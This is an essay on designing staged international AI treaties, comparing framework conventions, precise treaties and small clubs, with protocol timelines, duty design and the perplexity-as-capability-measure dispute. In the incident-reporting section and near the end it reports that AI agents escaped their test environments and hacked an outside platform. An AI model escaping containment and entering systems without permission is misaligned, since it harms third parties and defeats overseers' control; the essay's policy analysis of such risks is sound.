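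The new rules are strictest on reporting, where the pledges were loose. Under SB 53, a developer must publish its report by the time it deploys a new model, so Google would have found the Gemini delay much harder to defend. It might still have tried, because the statute's definition of deployment excludes access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model. But a free release to the whole public would be hard to fit into that exception, whatever the company called it.

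Neither set of rules sets a limit on acceptable risk. The companies write their own targets, as governments do under the Paris Agreement, and the law then holds them to what they wrote. SB 53 also lets a developer lower its own standard. It can drop a promise to pause, as Anthropic did, if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

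## Designs for introducing binding AI duties in stages

In late 2026 several political leaders called for international rules on the most advanced AI models. None offered a draft treaty, so governments can still choose which duties should bind first and how precise each should be.

### The proposals of September and November 2026

On 21 September the leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission issued a declaration led by Finland and Norway (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). They want "mandatory pre-deployment testing" by companies and shared reporting of serious safety incidents. Their wording on institutions is much weaker. UN members are to "explore creating" a body that could set standards, make verification possible and convene states when AI systems pass certain levels of ability. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention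 on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) describes the declaration as a call for binding oversight by governments, but the word "binding" does not appear in it. The United States and China did not sign (The Hague Insider, *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI*, 2026).

Five days later Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly that states should explore "the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". Garekar reports that Balakrishnan thought it too late to call for a halt to AI development. He suggested a new institution with some of the functions of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) or the UN's telecommunications agency. Prokerala's *Singapore urges UN convention on AI risks* (2026) reports that at another event he cited the law of the sea and climate treaties as examples. Governments spent nine years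 negotiating the 1982 law of the sea convention, which puts most of its rules in one text of 320 articles, whereas the climate convention left nearly all the detail for later.

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, made a third proposal on 23 November, at an AI safety summit in Barbados. He asked governments to "begin discussions" on a framework for managing AI risks, according to allAfrica (2026). The framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent oversight of advanced models. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) adds that he wants governments to develop it within a year. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so someone else will have to hold them to that deadline.

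The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the UN's main forum on the subject, next meets on 3 and 4 May 2027. The Center on International Cooperation, a research centre at New York University, expects the forum's chairs to work towards common understandings there, which is well short of negotiating a treaty (*The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance*, 2026). The centre also notes that including every country gives the forum its legitimacy but makes it hard to agree on more than the least willing countries will accept.

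*Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, by the lawyers Villalobos and Maas, analyses in more detail how a framework convention on AI might work. They think that without one, the United States and its allies might write a treaty on model safety that protects their lead, while China organises a rival group around sharing the benefits of AI. A framework convention could keep both groups in one system. It would also let governments wait until they know more before setting precise rules. Treaties are hard to amend, so a hurried, precise treaty could fix the wrong rules for decades.

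Villalobos and Maas also see a danger in waiting, because some risks from AI may be more immediate than those of climate change, or cause harm that is harder to repair. They therefore recommend a hybrid convention, with exact duties where states already agree and general ones elsewhere.

That principle is sensible, but they probably overestimate how much states agree on. Their evidence includes General Assembly resolutions in favour of "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, which almost any government can support without accepting a particular duty. One ban they suggest would cover highly advanced systems capable of longer-range planning. Companies already sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks, so governments would soon argue about what "highly advanced" means.

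### A precise treaty or a small club

Governments could instead try to agree on a precise treaty from the start. They did this for chemical weapons, but the talks took more than a decade, and the convention entered into force in 1997, over four years after states signed it. The landmine ban took under three years from the start of talks to entry into force, partly because its supporters went ahead without the largest military powers. The 1996 treaty against nuclear tests is also very precise, but it is still not in force because 44 named states, including the United States and China, must all ratify it first.

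A few leading states could also agree on exact rules and admit others later, as Downs recommends. The leading states in AI are the United States and China, which disagree about the UN's role. When the UN Security Council discussed advanced AI in September 2026, the American science adviser Michael Kratsios warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". But the two countries reached a narrow deal on AI incidents that month, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Other states could build on that deal if its terms turn out to be specific.

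The 20 countries behind the Finnish and Norwegian declaration could form a different kind of club. They host few of the leading developers, so they would mainly regulate what companies may sell to them.

### How long protocols have taken

A framework convention helps with an urgent problem only if a protocol follows in time. The table shows, for five cases, the time from the adoption of the convention until a protocol with specific duties took effect.

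| Convention | Protocol | Until adoption of the protocol | Until entry into force | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone, 1985 | Montreal | 2 years 6 months | 1 year 3 months | 3 years 9 months |
| Acid rain, 1979 | Helsinki, on sulphur | 5 years 8 months | 2 years 2 months | 7 years 10 months |
| Biodiversity, 1992 | Cartagena, on genetically modified organisms | 7 years 8 months | 3 years 7 months | 11 years 3 months |
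| Climate, 1992 | Kyoto | 5 years 7 months | 7 years 2 months | 12 years 9 months |
| Tobacco, 2003 | Illicit trade | 9 years 6 months | 5 years 10 months | 15 years 4 months |

Villalobos and Maas count from the convention's entry into force, which gives four months for ozone and about eleven years for climate. The ozone figure is low because the Vienna Convention took three and a half years to enter into force. Counting from adoption is better for this purpose, since governments have no specific duties before the convention enters into force either.

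If governments adopted an AI framework in November 2027, as Guterres hopes, a protocol would take effect in August 2031 at the speed of the ozone treaties and in March 2043 at the speed of the tobacco treaties. These dates may be optimistic, because the five conventions in the table all gained a protocol, and the table leaves out any convention that never did.

In the climate case, more than half of the wait came after governments had agreed on the text. Drafters can shorten that stage by requiring fewer ratifications, but the protocol may then take effect without the countries that matter most. Kyoto's ratification threshold was meant to prevent this, but Kyoto still took effect without the United States.

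### How the available time changes the choice

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a precise treaty would take four years to enter into force and has a 30 per cent chance of doing so, while a framework convention followed by a protocol would take five years and has a 50 per cent chance. The expected years of binding rules under each route are its chance of success multiplied by the available years that would remain after entry into force.

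Over ten years, the precise treaty gives an expected 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 years of binding rules and the framework gives 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. Over five years, the precise treaty gives 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 years and the framework gives none, because its protocol would only just be starting. The two routes give the same expected number of years over a period of six and a half years. So people should tend to prefer the precise treaty if they expect dangerous systems soon, even though that treaty will probably fail, and the framework if they expect them later.

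Five years is a fast schedule for a framework and a protocol. If writing the framework takes one year, the protocol has to follow about as quickly as it did for the ozone treaties. If the whole process took eight years, the framework would give only one year of binding rules over ten years, and it would not catch up with the precise treaty until year fourteen.

Governments could also try for a precise treaty first and start on a framework if that fails. If they take all four years to learn that the talks have failed, the expected total over ten years is 1.8 + 0.7 × 0.5 × 1 = 2.15, which is worse than starting with the framework. If they learn this after two years, the total is 1.8 + 0.7 × 0.5 × 3 = 2.85, which is better than starting with the framework. This assumes that the failed talks don't make the framework harder to negotiate. Governments that try for a precise treaty should therefore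 decide in advance when to give up.

A small club is a third option. Suppose it takes two years and has a 40 per cent chance of success, but covers only 60 per cent of the most advanced AI development.

| | Precise treaty | Framework and protocol | Small club |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until exact rules bind | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Chance of success | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| Share of advanced development covered | 100% | 100% | 60% |
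| Expected years of rules within 5 years, adjusted for coverage | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Expected years of rules within 10 years, adjusted for coverage | 1.8 | 2.5 | 1.9 |

The club does best if time is short. But it could hardly cover 60 per cent of advanced development without the United States. Covering that share may also bring less than 60 per cent of the benefit of full coverage if developers outside the club use the opportunity to catch up.

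### Duties that could be exact at once

The example assumes that all the rules are introduced on one date. A hybrid convention can do better by making some duties exact immediately, without waiting for the rest.

| Duty | What governments could specify now | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Report serious incidents | Which events count, who receives the report, how many hours or days the developer has | What counts as a near miss |
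| Admit inspectors | Which sites and records they may see, how much notice they give, who may remove passages from their reports | How to interpret what they find |
| Give notice of large training runs | The amount of computing that requires notice, how far ahead developers must give it | Whether that amount is still a good sign of ability |
| Keep models below a capability limit | Which measurements developers must publish | The limit itself |

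Incident reporting is probably the easiest place to start. The declaration of September 2026, Guterres's proposal and the US-China deal all include it. The events to be reported can also be defined simply. In July 2026, according to the Center on International Cooperation, AI agents built by OpenAI escaped from their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. To cover such cases, a clause could require a report within 72 hours of discovering that an AI system has entered an outside computer without permission. The EU's code of practice and California's SB 53 already set deadlines for incident reports, so many developers would have little to change.

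A nuclear precedent suggests that governments can agree on such a duty quickly. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986. In September, IAEA members adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, and it entered into force the next month because it needed only three states to consent. Its wording is not very exact, since a state must report "forthwith" and only if the accident could affect another state's safety. Agreement was also easier because members were promising to share information, which is a much easier promise to make than closing reactors.

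Inspector access needs more careful drafting. METR researchers studied from inside Anthropic how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that they could publish their main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company wanted to withhold information that could help its competitors.

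A developer may have a legitimate reason to redact evidence, but a duty to "cooperate with inspectors" would leave that decision to the company. Drafters could instead require developers to show the unredacted evidence to a small group of officials bound by secrecy. METR also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, a safeguard that a treaty could copy. Chemical weapons inspectors have a procedure called managed access, which lets a plant cover equipment unrelated to the inspection. This helps with the objection about trade secrets that contributed to the failure of the biological weapons protocol. METR adds that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even full access won't settle every dispute.

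A duty to give notice of training runs is easy to define with a number. The EU's AI Act already requires developers to notify regulators within two weeks once a model passes, or is sure to pass, 10^25 computing operations in training. But the number will become outdated as training becomes more efficient. If developers needed half as much computing each year to reach the same ability, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 6 × 10^24 in four years, below the European threshold. A treaty with a fixed threshold would then no longer cover models as capable as some it covers today.

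### The dispute over perplexity

A capability limit is harder because there is no agreed way to measure what should be limited. OpenAI and Anthropic published different views on this within two weeks of each other in late 2026, although both favour some form of common limits.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. A language model works by giving a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Perplexity measures how well it predicts text that it did not see in training. If the model always gives the correct token a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2. If it always gives it a quarter, its perplexity is 4. In general, for a text of *N* tokens in which the model gave the correct ones the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ,

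perplexity = exp( −(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N* ).

Developers usually report the logarithm of this number, called the loss. A lower loss means better prediction. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that OpenAI calculates it on a collection of its own internal source code.

Under the proposal, each company would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until it was good enough at understanding and monitoring its models. Loss is useful here because it is a single number that falls fairly smoothly as models improve. Developers can also predict it reasonably well before a long training run, so they would often know in advance that a planned model would cross the limit.

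Kaplan (2026), replying for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, objects mainly that loss describes a model only after pretraining, the first stage of training. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for solving problems and completing tasks, which can make it far more capable without changing the loss. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, gives some of the figures. The last column is Anthropic's index of overall ability, where higher is better.

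| OpenAI model | Loss | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Suppose a treaty had banned models with a loss below 0.89. The rule would be exact and a company could comply with it fully, but it would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, a more capable model that scored 12 points higher. A loss threshold would have the same weakness with three Anthropic models, which had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

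Kaplan also objects that developers can shift the number by changing how they arrange the training or the format of the test. Kaplan adds that a limit on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

A defender of perplexity could argue that loss measures a model's potential. GPT-4.5 had less of the later training than o3, and on this view its low loss showed how much further a company could have developed it. Pachocki also wanted to use loss alongside other measurements, so the simple ban above is not OpenAI's proposal. The blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls perplexity a good candidate for one of these measurements. But a treaty with an exact limit needs either one measure or a rule for combining several, and the two companies haven't agreed on either.

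This resembles the cap on CFC production capacity proposed in 1985, which would also have been exact but aimed at the wrong thing. Governments could respond as they did then, by leaving the limit open while they improve the measurements, but the measurements themselves need not be vague. A convention could require large developers to report loss, test scores and other figures every six months. oaoage reports that Anthropic wants to track overall ability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. The company has also begun to publish figures, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, on how much of its research AI performs, how well it oversees its AI agents and how it divides its computing power.

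The companies would need a common test for this to work. Each now measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast the losses are falling but not the losses themselves. A neutral body could hold a collection of unpublished text and test every company's models on it. It would have to replace the text regularly, in case a developer obtained a copy and trained on it. Europe's monitoring stations did a similar job for acid rain.

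### Ways to make the later stages arrive

A promise to add rules later gives a reluctant government no reason to hurry. Drafters can include several provisions in the first treaty to encourage faster action, and each has been tried before.

The simplest design is a deadline for negotiating protocols. Villalobos and Maas suggest listing the protocols that members must negotiate, perhaps with a time limit for each. Governments met the 1987 date for an ozone protocol and the 1997 date for Kyoto, but missed the 2025 target for strengthening the biological weapons ban and the 2026 date for the pandemic annex. Members can also fulfil a duty to negotiate without reaching agreement. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has required its members to pursue talks on disarmament since 1970, and the nuclear powers still have thousands of warheads.

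A deadline has more force if the reluctant side loses something it wants by missing it. In the pandemic case, nobody gets any part of the agreement until the annex is finished. An AI convention could withhold only some benefits. For example, members might share chips and safety research for the first three years, then stop if they had not adopted a protocol on testing. The countries that most want the sharing would then press the others to finish the protocol. But the sharing would have to matter to the states holding up the protocol, or ending it would hurt only the states that were willing to adopt one.

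An automatic trigger changes a treaty's rules when a specified event occurs, without new negotiations. The Second London Naval Treaty of 1936 limited battleship guns to a calibre of 14 inches, but the limit would rise to 16 inches if Japan or any other member of the earlier naval treaty did not accept it by April 1937. Japan refused, and the limit rose. The trigger weakened the rule to protect members against being outgunned.

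An AI treaty could use some triggers to impose duties and others to suspend them. It might require outside testing once any developer reports that AI performs more than half of its research, and suspend a limit if a country outside the treaty exceeds it. Under the declaration of September 2026, crossing a capability threshold would lead only to a meeting of states. That is easier for states to accept, and a meeting called too early does little harm. A trigger that imposes duties needs a reliable measurement, so the problem with perplexity applies here too. A company that measures itself could also underreport AI's share of its research to avoid the duty.

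Adjustment by vote suits thresholds that become outdated, such as the computing threshold for training runs. According to Gehring, states accepted it in the Montreal Protocol because they knew the chemicals well. They know much less about future AI systems, so a vote with limited scope might be more acceptable. For instance, members could let a two-thirds majority change the computing threshold by up to a factor of ten every two years, but require ratification for any new kind of duty.

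The ozone treaties also had expert panels whose findings made it harder to dispute the need for a change. The UN already has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Guterres told the Security Council that it gives every government a common body of evidence, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The panel could publish its reports a few months before each vote.

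Benefits reserved for members give states a reason to join and to stay. The Montreal Protocol did this by restricting trade with non-members, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty offers its members help with civilian nuclear power. At the Barbados summit, President Macron of France said that access to markets should depend on accepting the principles of the Paris Call, according to allAfrica. Villalobos and Maas suggest making market access depend on meeting international risk management standards.

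Withholding such benefits tends to be less effective when an outsider is powerful enough. India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested nuclear weapons, yet in 2008 the main nuclear suppliers agreed, at American urging, to allow nuclear trade with it. In AI, the United States and China already have the best models, and the United States also designs the leading chips, so other countries have few benefits to withhold from them. The Netherlands is a partial exception because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But those machines contain American parts, which gives the US government considerable influence over who can buy them.

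An expiry clause forces members to reconsider the treaty. When the Non-Proliferation Treaty's first term ended in 1995, its members extended it indefinitely in return for promises about disarmament and regular reviews. But the end of the Kyoto Protocol's first period let Japan and Russia refuse new limits. Reluctant states can wait for exact limits to expire, whereas states that rely on loose clauses and exemptions have to negotiate replacements when those expire. So an AI convention could, for example, exempt research and internal use for four years, after which the ordinary reporting duties would apply to them unless members agreed otherwise.

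Under this last design, the rules tighten if talks fail, whereas they usually stay weak. That will make it hard to get governments to sign. Suppose a state would accept the exemption if it were permanent but thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that it will lapse. The state will value the treaty almost as if the exemption did not exist, and may stay out. A longer exemption might bring it in, but would leave a gap in the rules for more years.

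### Objections to starting in stages

Some critics worry that an early, weak treaty could falsely reassure voters and ministers that the problem was under control, and so delay national laws. Villalobos and Maas share part of this worry, since some governments will treat the minimum in a framework convention as all they need to do.

The size of this effect is unknown, but it wouldn't have to be large to matter. In the timing example, the framework route fails half the time. If governments also delay their own laws by two years in those cases, the average loss is one year. If a year of national rules counts the same as a year of treaty rules, the framework's 2.5 years over a decade fall to 1.5, below the precise treaty's 1.8. Staging can reduce the problem if the first duties produce information, such as regular incident reports, that would make it harder to believe that nothing was wrong.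 It would also help if the treaty left national laws untouched and explicitly allowed members to go further.

Weak terms can also become permanent. The climate convention's list of countries shaped negotiations for decades, and a permanent exemption for internal use could do the same in AI. But Villalobos and Maas are right that an exact treaty can become entrenched too, since any treaty is difficult to amend. Easy amendment procedures and end dates on concessions are better protection than exact wording. Drafters should be most careful about lists of exempt states, because those states will defend their places on them.

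The objection about verification is harder to answer. Outsiders can detect a large data centre because it needs thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, but they can't easily see what the chips are doing. Reinforcement learning makes verification harder still, because a company can use it to improve a model a great deal after the training run it reported. Even the developer may not know how well a safeguard works. Balakrishnan said that anyone who claims to have complete control of an AI system's off switch "is fooling you", according to Prokerala.

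A treaty could begin with duties that leave records. Inspectors can compare a company's notice of a training run with its electricity bills, chip purchases and computer logs, and staff can report a concealed incident. These checks will miss some violations, but the biological weapons case suggests that waiting for perfect verification can leave a treaty with none. An exact capability limit that nobody can check would be a mistake, because members that complied could fall behind those that secretly ignored it and would have no way to prove the violation.

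The absence of the great powers is the most serious difficulty. If the United States stays outside, a treaty can't bind it to inspect its own companies, but other countries could still set conditions on what those companies sell. At the Barbados summit, the host, Prime Minister Mia Mottley, said that AI systems should be sold on the condition that buyers can cut them off in an emergency, according to allAfrica. A large group of countries setting the same condition would have more influence than Barbados alone, and companies might then adopt the standard everywhere to avoid making separate products.

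But conditions of sale don't apply to models that a company trains and uses internally. The July escape from OpenAI's test environments happened before any sale, and the victims had no contract to enforce. To address such risks, the other countries need the United States and China to participate, or at least to agree with each other. Their deal on incidents is narrow, but it may do more to address these risks than a convention that neither joins. The other governments could write their own reporting duty so that the two countries' reports would satisfy it. Either country could then join later without changing its procedures.
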